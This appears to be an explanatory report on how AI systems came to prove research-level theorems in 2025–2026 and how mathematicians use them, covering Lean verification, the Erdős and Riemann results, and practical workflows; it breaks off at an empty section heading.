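# AI-generated mathematics and the work of human mathematicians: productivity, costs and changing roles

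## What does a research mathematician do, and where has AI entered the work?

AI-generated mathematics is mathematical work, most often a proof, that an AI system produces wholly or largely. Computers have helped mathematicians calculate for some 80 years, but with few exceptions people found the proofs. That began to change in the second half of 2025. In March 2026, *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) urged mathematicians to prepare for disruption, because AI could by then prove research-level theorems. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

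Finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's job, and AI has entered some parts of the job much more than others.

### The basic terms

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, and a proof is a chain of reasoning that covers every case. Euclid's theorem, for instance, is that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result's prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. A computer that searched for primes one at a time could never prove this, because the search would never end.

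A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think is probably true but cannot yet prove. A single counterexample, a case where the statement fails, disproves it. For example, n² + n + 41 gives the primes 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it continues to give primes up to n = 39. It would be natural to conjecture that it always does, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Research conjectures can be disproved in the same way. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* treats as a turning point.

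An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) gave the example of whether a sum like π + e can be written as a fraction. Pak expected such questions to stay open for centuries and doubted that AI could make any progress on them.

Most of the AI systems in this story are large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that answer in text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ask one for a proof that the primes never run out and it will produce something close to Euclid's argument. Nothing about fluent text guarantees that the argument in it is right, though, which is why formal proof matters so much here. A formal proof is a proof in a programming language, so that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most widely used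 language and checker of this kind. A complete Lean proof can be very short:

`theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

Everything before the symbol `:=` is the claim, which here is that two natural numbers have the same sum in either order. The proof comes after it, and here it just cites a fact already in Lean's library. If someone changes the claim to `a + b = a`, Lean reports an error.

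Long proofs work on the same principle. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that people can split a problem into small pieces, solve each one, and put them back together knowing that every piece is correct. Many of the pieces come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean by hand is slow and takes expertise, so mathematicians increasingly leave it to AI, a practice called autoformalization. An opinion piece in Live Science describes one such case, in which a startup's AI agent confirmed the sphere-packing proofs that won Maryna Viazovska a 2022 Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

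A Lean check establishes that the code proves the statement as typed. People still have to settle whether that statement is the one mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted the typed statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves that same statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

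### From a question to a textbook

One evening in October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a problem he had already tried a few times. Ryu works in optimization theory, the study of how to find the smallest value of a function. He had chosen the problem for the usual reasons researchers do, because it looked within reach and a handful of specialists cared about it. "I know 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution," he told Quanta Magazine.

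The problem concerns walking downhill. Picture a bowl-shaped function f as a landscape. The standard method, gradient descent, starts at some point and repeatedly steps in the steepest downward direction:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - s\,\nabla f(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the position after k steps, $\nabla f$ points straight uphill, and s sets the size of the step. The method gets to the bottom but can take a very long time about it. In 1983 the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov added momentum. The walker first drifts a little further in the direction of the last step, to a point $y_k$, and only then corrects downhill:

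$$y_k = x_k + \beta_k\,(x_k - x_{k-1}), \qquad x_{k+1} = y_k - s\,\nabla f(y_k)$$

The number $\beta_k$ controls how much momentum carries over. Momentum speeds up the search, but it can also make the points overshoot the minimum. For 42 years, nobody could determine whether the points always settle at a minimum or could swing around it for ever.

After choosing a problem, a researcher reads to find methods to borrow and to check that nobody has already solved it. AI was useful for this early on. Pak called ChatGPT "fantastic" at finding references, because it picks up connections in meaning that Google Scholar misses. Literature search is also the first use listed in OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation between its research chief, Mark Chen, and Terence Tao of UCLA. Tao, a Fields medallist, is probably the best-known mathematician to have taken up these tools.

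Mathematicians then work out examples and form conjectures from them. Ryu could skip this stage because Nesterov had already posed the question. Five other mathematicians, among them Jordan Ellenberg of Wisconsin and Geordie Williamson of Sydney, used AI for it in the same month. They studied the network of all possible orders of a deck of n cards, in which two orders are linked if swapping two cards turns one into the other. They wanted to find pairs of orders for which the part of the network between them is as complicated as possible, as measured by the d-invariant. They had a colleague at Google DeepMind run AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini writes programs and a selection process keeps improving the best ones. After one night it had produced about 50 lines of code.

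Ellenberg noticed that when n was a power of 2, the program shrank to about five lines. The group studied those cases and found that the networks formed hypercubes, higher-dimensional versions of the cube, although they had asked for something else. The program had produced the pattern, but people who knew the subject had to recognize it. "We thought about it and realized it was a gigantic hypercube," Ellenberg said.

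Proving is one stage of a mathematician's work, though outsiders tend to think of it as the whole job. ChatGPT gave Ryu one wrong proof after another, but the steps before each error were often correct and sometimes useful. Ryu checked each attempt and put the correct parts into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of this over three days, Ryu had a proof for a simplified version of the problem, and a few days later had the full result that Nesterov's method converges.

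Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues divided the work with AI differently. Systems built on Gemini proved a simple case of their problem in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The proof was clear enough for the mathematicians to see how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the AI filled in the details.

In both projects, the mathematicians checked the AI's work line by line. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich pointed out that no trained person would make as many basic errors as the AI does while also coming up with subtle and original ideas, so the usual instincts about whose work to trust are not much help.

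A checked proof then needs a write-up that other people can follow. In his August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) finds that AI's grammar and formatting are close to flawless but its sense of emphasis is poor, lingering on trivial steps and hurrying past new ones. Human authors leave signs of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a small auxiliary theorem), which readers can use to judge where to slow down.

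Mathematicians post a paper online as a preprint and submit it to a journal, where an editor asks specialists to referee it. Referees judge whether the proof is correct and whether the result is worth publishing. They are volunteers and get little credit for the work. Ryu thought his theorem would have been good enough for a top optimization journal even if AI had not been involved.

After a result is published, the field still has to understand it through proof digestion, which includes talks, surveys, simplifications and, for the most important results, textbooks. A textbook presents a theorem in its natural generality, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one where AI has least to offer. But Ryu was using LLMs to prepare lecture notes before he worked on the Nesterov problem, and they occasionally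 gave him simpler proofs than the ones he had.

Finally, other people build on the result, sometimes within months. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the May counterexample to Erdős's conjecture had inspired further work.

Tao summarizes this work as a chain of five stages, from solving a problem to absorbing the answer into the standard theory, and argues that only the first was ever an explicit goal of the profession. He deliberately leaves out teaching and supervising students. He also leaves out building new theories, which he considers at least as significant as solving problems.

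### Why proof suits machine learning

AI has advanced fastest in the middle of the research process, when a mathematician has a precise question and wants a proof. One reason is that answers can be graded automatically. Developers can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, check the attempts with the proof checker Lean or against a known answer, and then train the model to produce more like those that passed.

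Few sciences can check results automatically, as mathematics can with proofs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an episode about Kepler and Newton, uses astronomy as the contrast. Copernicus correctly put the sun at the centre but gave the planets circular orbits, and a better theory in that state can make worse predictions than the one it replaces. An automatic grader in the sixteenth century might well have rejected his theory for that reason. Confirming a correct idea took decades or longer.

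Mathematics also suits language models because they learn from text, and much of mathematics exists as digital text with the reasoning written out. Tao points out that the material they train on has been refined over centuries, as people kept restating and improving the standard theories. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so an attempt at a problem doesn't have to wait for something like a chemical reaction. The attempt on the card-shuffling networks needed a computer and one night.

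There are also commercial reasons. Avigad told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as a key to general intelligence. Tao adds that a solved problem is an achievement a company can announce and quantify.

All of this applies to correctness. No program can reliably grade whether a theorem is interesting or whether an explanation helps people think, so the same training method has much less feedback to use for the first and last steps of the sequence, choosing problems and making sense of the answers.

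### How mathematicians earned a living before 2026

Hardly anybody earned money directly from a theorem. Most research mathematicians held university posts, and their salaries covered teaching as well as research. A typical career ran from a doctorate through one or more temporary research jobs to, for some, a permanent post. Grants from public bodies such as the US National Science Foundation paid for students, travel and time away from teaching. Journals paid neither authors nor referees. The Millennium Prize Problems, which offered $1 million for each of seven questions, were a famous exception, but mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026.

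Theorems helped mathematicians get jobs by serving as evidence of talent. A hiring committee cannot observe mathematical talent, and often nobody on it works in the candidate's specialty. But a proof that other capable people had looked for and missed was very hard to fake. Finding it might take years, while a specialist could confirm it in weeks or months. So committees judged candidates by their publication lists and letters from experts. Credit for a result went to whoever published it first, and refereeing and exposition counted for much less. The mathematician David Bessis has called this the "theorem economy".

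Counting solved problems was a fair measure of progress toward the other goals of mathematics because, Tao argues, the goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, which other researchers took up and students learned. Journals, rules of priority, hiring criteria and prizes all developed under what Tao calls proof scarcity. He expects them to work badly under proof abundance, when proofs are plentiful and easy to produce.

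### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

Accounts of AI in mathematics usually start with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students. Its problems have known answers, so a good score did not show that AI could do research, but it led many mathematicians to try the models themselves. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced Google DeepMind's result two days after OpenAI published its own. Willison (2025) noted that both companies' models scored 35 points out of 42.

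- 19 and 21 July 2025: OpenAI and then Google DeepMind report gold-medal scores at the Olympiad.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces that an internal model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI publishes ten results on long-standing open problems, in fields from geometry to group theory.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time.
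- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covering 372 problems by the count of Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certify it the next day.

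## Which research problems can AI solve, and which still resist it?

By December 2026, AI systems had solved well-known problems in most areas of mathematics. Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open, along with thousands of lesser questions, and mathematicians could not reliably predict which of them would be solved next.

### How many famous problems have fallen

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the analysis came out on 2 December. In the whole period from 1992 to 2025 mathematicians had resolved fewer than that, or less than one a year, and the previous record for a single year was four.

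Counting mentions doesn't require anyone to judge which problems matter, but it favours problems that are old, have a memorable name or belong to a large field. It also favours statements that people use as assumptions. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and every such paper raises its rank. Ryu's question about Nesterov's method, which mattered to perhaps ten people, would get few mentions. The method misses new theories entirely, because nobody had posed them as problems.

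ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead. LLMs compare problems in pairs on criteria such as how central each one is to its field and how much a solution would affect other fields, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into a list. One concern is that people use the list to measure the progress of the same kind of system that judged the problems. Still, the two rankings give a similar picture. Leech and colleagues count results on 90 of the 500 problems in OpenAI's October release alone.

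Any count of solved problems depends on what qualifies as solved. The 6 October edition of ProofAtlas listed 238 problems as open and another 243 as open with some special cases solved. OpenAI described 63% of its October problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share of AI counterexamples in the October release, 78 of 372. The two sets of AI results probably overlap a good deal, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A counterexample can also be as hard to find as a proof, as the best-known one of 2026 shows.

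### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair contains two points, so a grid of n points has about 2n such pairs.

You can get more pairs by choosing a distance that occurs in more directions. On the same grid, each inner point has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along the axes, and eight lie at offsets such as (3, 4), because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives about 6n pairs at distance 5, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns that distance into 1. Bigger grids have distances that occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, though extremely slowly.

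Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Write u(n) for the largest possible number of unit pairs. The conjecture was that for every ε > 0, however small,

$$u(n) < n^{1+\varepsilon} \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n.$$

The best proven upper bound, from 1984, was a constant times $n^{4/3}$. To disprove the conjecture, you need a fixed exponent above 1 that point sets keep exceeding as n grows. The counterexample therefore has to be an infinite family of arrangements, together with a proof that the family works, so a computer could not have found it by trying arrangements one by one.

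An internal OpenAI model found a proof using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a benchmark of unsolved problems, cites the result as an autonomous contribution, meaning the model did the mathematics without human help along the way.

People were essential both before and after the model's result. Erdős posed the question, and The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) describes his hundreds of unsolved problems as a kind of proving ground for the AI industry. Within weeks, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers took a week to adapt the core technique and disprove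 another major conjecture.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis took more human guidance, at least at the start. It concerns the zeta function, which one can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

These formulas work when s is greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that the places where it equals zero control how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros in this strip lie on its center line, where the real part is 1/2.

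If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is off by little more than √x. For example, there are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the square root of 10¹⁶ is 100 million.

For over a century, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at each edge of the strip. In the October release, an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The error in the estimate is therefore at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, which is 100 trillion for x = 10¹⁶. This result is far weaker than Riemann's claim, but the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving a result this strong without also proving the full hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+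 solutions* (2026), had thought of it as "complete science fiction".

The full hypothesis followed within weeks. The timeline in Alpöge's letter, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November. By then Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which covers a family of functions similar to zeta.

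Their argument descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for an easier version of the hypothesis. In that version, the aim is to bound the number N of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero there many times over, in the way that (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each solution counts m times, then

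$$N \cdot m \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

The more repeated roots you can force without raising the polynomial's degree too much, the better the bound. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating. For example, (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivative, which Alpöge describes as the obstacle to extending the method to the primes.

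Alpöge chose the direction. The work started from a simplified "toy" setting in which two different ideas worked together, one of them already new and surprising. Alpöge then guided the work to the right analogue of that setting in the real problem. This led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. They planned to use a chain of lifts, with each lift acting as a repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians, counted tens of comparable steps, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

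Only Alpöge has described who did what. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and so has a reason to overstate Claude's share, but a mathematician who does this also gives up much personal credit. The account is at least specific about which setting Alpöge chose and which step Claude supplied.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. On the same day, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explained why Lean was a much harder test than asking another language model whether the argument looked convincing. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof the next day with several independent proof-checkers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that the proof could therefore be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs.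 *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) links to a further check hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been circulating a competing draft proof for months, more than 900 pages long and written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems, and other mathematicians are still working through it.

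### The remaining Millennium problems

Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s, and AI has since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. According to a Yam News report from late November 2026, the problems still unsolved were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem.

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. A Sudoku solution, for instance, takes moments to check but much longer to find. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. Within a week, traders on a real-money market raised the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over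 50%. Mowshowitz thought that the traders had overreacted about the near term, but that the odds for 2029 and later were too low.

The Hodge conjecture is about which higher-dimensional features of shapes defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. The Yang–Mills problem, which is still unsolved, comes from physics. It calls for a rigorous version of the quantum theory behind the nuclear forces and a proof that the lightest particle in that theory has a mass above zero, a property known as the mass gap.

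AI has got further with the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns elliptic curves such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which gives another solution in fractions. By repeating constructions like this, you can get infinitely many solutions from one. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points you need to generate its infinitely many solutions, and for this curve it is 1. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured that you can find the rank from a function related to zeta.

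Every elliptic curve has infinitely many closely related curves, called its quadratic twists. Two of OpenAI's October results together establish the full Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer formula for almost all twists of every curve with rational coefficients, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release. Neither result comes with a Lean proof. One also proves Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture, which implies that almost all twists have rank 0 or 1. The exceptions are therefore mostly curves of higher rank, where mathematicians' existing methods were already weakest.

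### Searching for curves of high rank

Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a limit, and people have been searching for record-breaking curves for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes this search in its collection of unsolved problems, all of which have answers that a program can check. To show that a curve has rank at least 30, you only have to give 30 independent solutions.

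Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the rank record from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Elkies constructed a family of curves that already have high rank, then searched it for members with extra solutions. Quanta Magazine's November article presents the race as evidence of AI's current limits. AI helped people search more effectively using a human idea, but it hasn't produced a new idea to replace it. AI contributed much less here than Claude did to the Riemann hypothesis, even though a rank record is far easier to verify.

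### Questions with no fixed target

The problems discussed so far all have a definite answer. Mathematicians also set themselves looser tasks, such as "find a good formula for X", where a correct answer can be useless. In 1964, C. P. Willans published an exact formula for the nth prime. Lean could verify that the formula is correct, but using it requires adding up 2ⁿ terms. Finding the 100th prime this way would mean adding about 10³⁰ terms, while a person can list the first 100 primes by hand in an afternoon.

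Whether a formula is good depends on what people want it for. They might want one that is quick to compute, simple enough to remember, or helpful in explaining why the primes behave as they do. Sometimes a researcher can turn such a goal into a score for the computer to improve, as Ellenberg and Williamson's group did with the d-invariant. Choosing the score is part of the mathematics, and a badly chosen one will produce something like Willans's formula. Conjectures raise the same difficulty. Nicholas Williams noted in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians have to work out what the good conjectures should be before anyone can prove them.

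### An uneven boundary

It was fairly clear which problems older mathematical software could solve. A program could check every case of a finite problem if there weren't too many, and it was little use otherwise. Tao argued in September 2026 that nobody can say as clearly which problems current AI can solve. In many areas it has evened out the differences in difficulty that mathematicians used as a guide, though some problems are certainly still hard for it.

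Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. An AI system is an algorithm, so there will always be some equations it can't decide. One of OpenAI's October papers extends the 1970 theorem to solutions in fractions. But these results don't identify which of the problems people care about are hard.

Group theory, the study of symmetry, shows how irregular AI's successes can be. Xiaolei Wu found nearly all the major open problems in his field on OpenAI's October list. The list included a disproof of the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture but not the closely related Whitehead conjecture. Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady had proved in 1997 that the two conjectures cannot both be true. A mathematician who knew the subject well would have had little reason to expect AI to settle one and leave the other.

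A problem's subject is also a poor guide to whether AI can solve it, partly because the models easily apply methods from one subject to another. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave in the long run.

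Companies' relative strengths also change quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that Anthropic's Claude models were worse at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, though the gap might be narrowing. Six months later an internal Claude model was finishing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters were also far off on timing. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a proof in 2035, and Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

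In January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that AI might remain uneven at mathematics. The year's results have been compatible with that, but AI's weaknesses have changed too fast for anyone to plan around them.

### What unpublished failures hide

Tao attributes the lack of a clear boundary between the problems AI can and can't solve partly to the speed of change and partly to AI companies, which mostly don't report their failures. If a company's AI solved 50 of 1,000 problems it attempted in number theory and all five it attempted in topology, it would probably be stronger in topology, but it would look much stronger in number theory if the company announced only the solved problems.

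OpenAI said in October that it had posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. That total doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve, or how close it came. Henry Wilton, a group theorist, complained in Proofs and Prompts that the company had not explained how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed, and argued that no serious scientific discussion of the tools was possible without that information. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

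Failures that outsiders observe firsthand can also mislead. Wu had repeatedly failed to get ChatGPT to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F, and guessed that he lacked the newest model or a large enough computing budget. The October release contained the answer. His failed attempts were evidence about one model on one budget, but an outsider could not tell them apart from evidence that the problem was hard.

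A fairer test fixes the problems in advance and reports every outcome. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports how several AI systems did on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. It includes the problems and results, with links to the human solutions, the AI solutions and the referees' reports. Epoch AI announced a larger test in September, with 68 significant Erdős problems that were open as of August. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose them. Each system has to prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget. A system that fails may still succeed with more money or a few months later, but the failure and the budget are on record.

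## How do working mathematicians use AI, and how many do?

Tests with fixed problems measure what an AI system can do by itself. Working mathematicians also give AI much smaller jobs, from finding a reference to proving a single step. The more they hand over, the less they know in advance about what the answer should look like, and the harder it is to check. Epoch AI found acknowledgments of some AI use in a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026. The real share is probably higher, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

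### Searching, computing and checking a draft

The lightest use of AI is searching for references. The mathematician describes a result in ordinary words, and the model returns a list of papers with a summary of each. The mathematician then has to open each paper and check that it contains the theorem. Henkel (2025) warns in *The Mathematician's Assistant*, a guide for researchers, that a model without web access will often name a paper on the right subject that doesn't contain the result. The first wrong answer can also affect later ones. Even if the user then uploads the correct paper, the model may fail to find the passage or report one that isn't there.

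A successful AI search can turn up connections that people have overlooked in their own work. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes contacting the people who wrote 152 new papers. One replied that AI had found a link between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

Code and examples are nearly as easy to check. A mathematician might ask for a program that tests a conjecture on the first million cases, or for a network with an unusual combination of properties. They can verify the network directly and try the program on cases where they already know the answer. Such a program would immediately show that n² + n + 41 is not prime at n = 40.

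The quality of the code is hard to predict, though. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, machine-learning theorists at the University of Pennsylvania, used AI to write the code for a paper's experiments. They report in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* (2026) that it could quickly produce large amounts of complicated working code, then spend hours failing to make the program print which round of a loop it had reached.

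Mathematicians also ask AI what is wrong with a finished draft, then have to decide which of its objections are valid. Henkel noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged correct steps in human proofs. Such false alarms only take up some of the author's time. Missed errors are worse, because the author can't tell from the AI's objections that they exist.

Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, reports in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them. Gehrunger and others at MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, used GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers and search for counterexamples. It flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026.

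That 1.5% is two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Gehrunger thinks it likely happened because some authors had already checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found. But recent papers also contain more AI-generated arguments, and a model may be worse at finding errors in those. The data don't show whether papers have become more reliable or their errors have become harder to detect.

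### Proving a lemma

When a mathematician asks AI to prove a lemma, the AI supplies part of the argument itself. The mathematician gives it a precise statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and gets back a proof to read line by line. One respondent to the survey in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) admitted to using AI for technical lemmas "more than I would like", but refused to ask it for whole solutions.

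Kearns and Roth point out that the argument needed for a lemma is often standard in a field other than the author's own, and AI models cover nearly every field to some extent.

A typical error is to omit a condition that the proof needs. Henkel (2026), in *Researching with Thinking Models*, calls this the "illusion of rigour" and gives compactness as an example of a condition that can be missing. An interval is compact if it has finite length and includes both its endpoints. A continuous function on the interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 always has a largest value, but without the endpoints it may not. For example, f(x) = x then gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. The sentence "let M be the largest value of f" looks equally professional in a proof about either interval, but it is justified only for the first.

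### From a sketch to a full proof

In summer 2025, Kearns and Roth had a general outline of the proofs for a new paper and used AI agents to fill in the details and write them up. The 50-page paper took three weeks instead of the months they would normally have needed.

It concerns a network of learners that share a dataset but see different features of it. To predict house prices, for example, one might see the floor area and another the age of the house. Each learner fits the best linear formula it can, using its own features and the predictions it receives, then passes on its prediction.

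For one theorem, Kearns and Roth told the AI that they expected some learner in a long enough chain to get close to the best linear formula using all the features. Their reason, which they also gave the AI, was that the error never increases along the chain.

The idea behind this fits in a few lines. A learner can always copy the prediction it receives, so it never has to do worse than the learner before it. If $E_i$ is the average squared error of the i-th learner in a chain of k, then

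$$E_1 \ge E_2 \ge \dots \ge E_k \ge 0.$$

Now cut the chain into blocks of m learners, and suppose that the learners in each block see all the features between them. The error can fall by at most $E_1$ over the whole chain, and there are k/m blocks, so in at least one block it falls by no more than

$$\frac{E_1}{k/m} = \frac{m}{k}\,E_1.$$

With 1,000 learners in blocks of 10, some block reduces the error by at most 1% of $E_1$. No learner in that block could gain much from its own features. Together, these learners have every feature, so the prediction they pass along must already be close to the best one.

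This still isn't a proof. For instance, the prediction changes slightly from one learner to the next inside the block, and somebody has to quantify "close". The AI turned informal remarks like this into definitions, a precise theorem and a detailed argument. It also proved a simple lemma, new to Kearns and Roth, that shortened their argument.

Kearns and Roth estimate that the AI's proofs were correct perhaps three-quarters of the time. If a paper needs ten such proofs and the errors are independent, all ten will be right at the first attempt only about 6% of the time. Once they had identified a mistake, they could often get a correct version, but building on an uncorrected mistake tended to lead to a dead end. They were unusually able to spot mistakes because they already knew roughly how the proofs should go.

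By March 2026, when the essay came out, they had written papers in which AI contributed ideas crucial to the final results. They believed these papers were substantially better than anything they would have produced without AI. This is their judgement of their own work, published on the research site of Amazon, which sells AI services, and the essay doesn't identify the ideas.

### Henkel's copilot procedure

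Henkel's guide dates from September 2025 and expects less of AI. It casts the AI as a copilot, which makes suggestions and does calculations, and the mathematician as the pilot, who chooses the direction and verifies everything. Put together, its practical advice comes to something like this:

1. Choose a model that suits the task, and keep a separate chat for each problem.
2. Upload the papers you want the model to use, because its recall of the literature is unreliable.
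3. Ask for several different attempts at a hard step.
4. Check whether an answer is plausible, then test it against the literature, with code or with a different model.
5. If an error keeps coming back after you have corrected it, start a new chat.

The advice to use a different model comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-generated proofs of contest problems. Human graders accepted 43% of them. The best model graded 85% of proofs correctly, compared with 90% for humans. But of four models that graded each other's work as well as their own, three were least accurate on their own proofs.

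Henkel thought at the time that AI was a long way from resolving major conjectures. Less than nine months later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Much of Henkel's procedure is still useful, though, and it might have saved Kearns and Roth some irritation. After they told their AI that a small side project was finished, it kept suggesting for days that they return to the project. They think this happened because the model kept only an incomplete summary of the conversation. Henkel instead attributes similar behaviour to earlier conclusions that stay in the conversation and resurface. Starting a new chat would probably help in either case.

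Henkel recommends asking AI for ideas, especially outside one's own field, and Kearns and Roth checked its proofs. Their approaches differ mainly in how good they expect AI's ideas to be, partly because they wrote at different times.

### Attempting the whole problem

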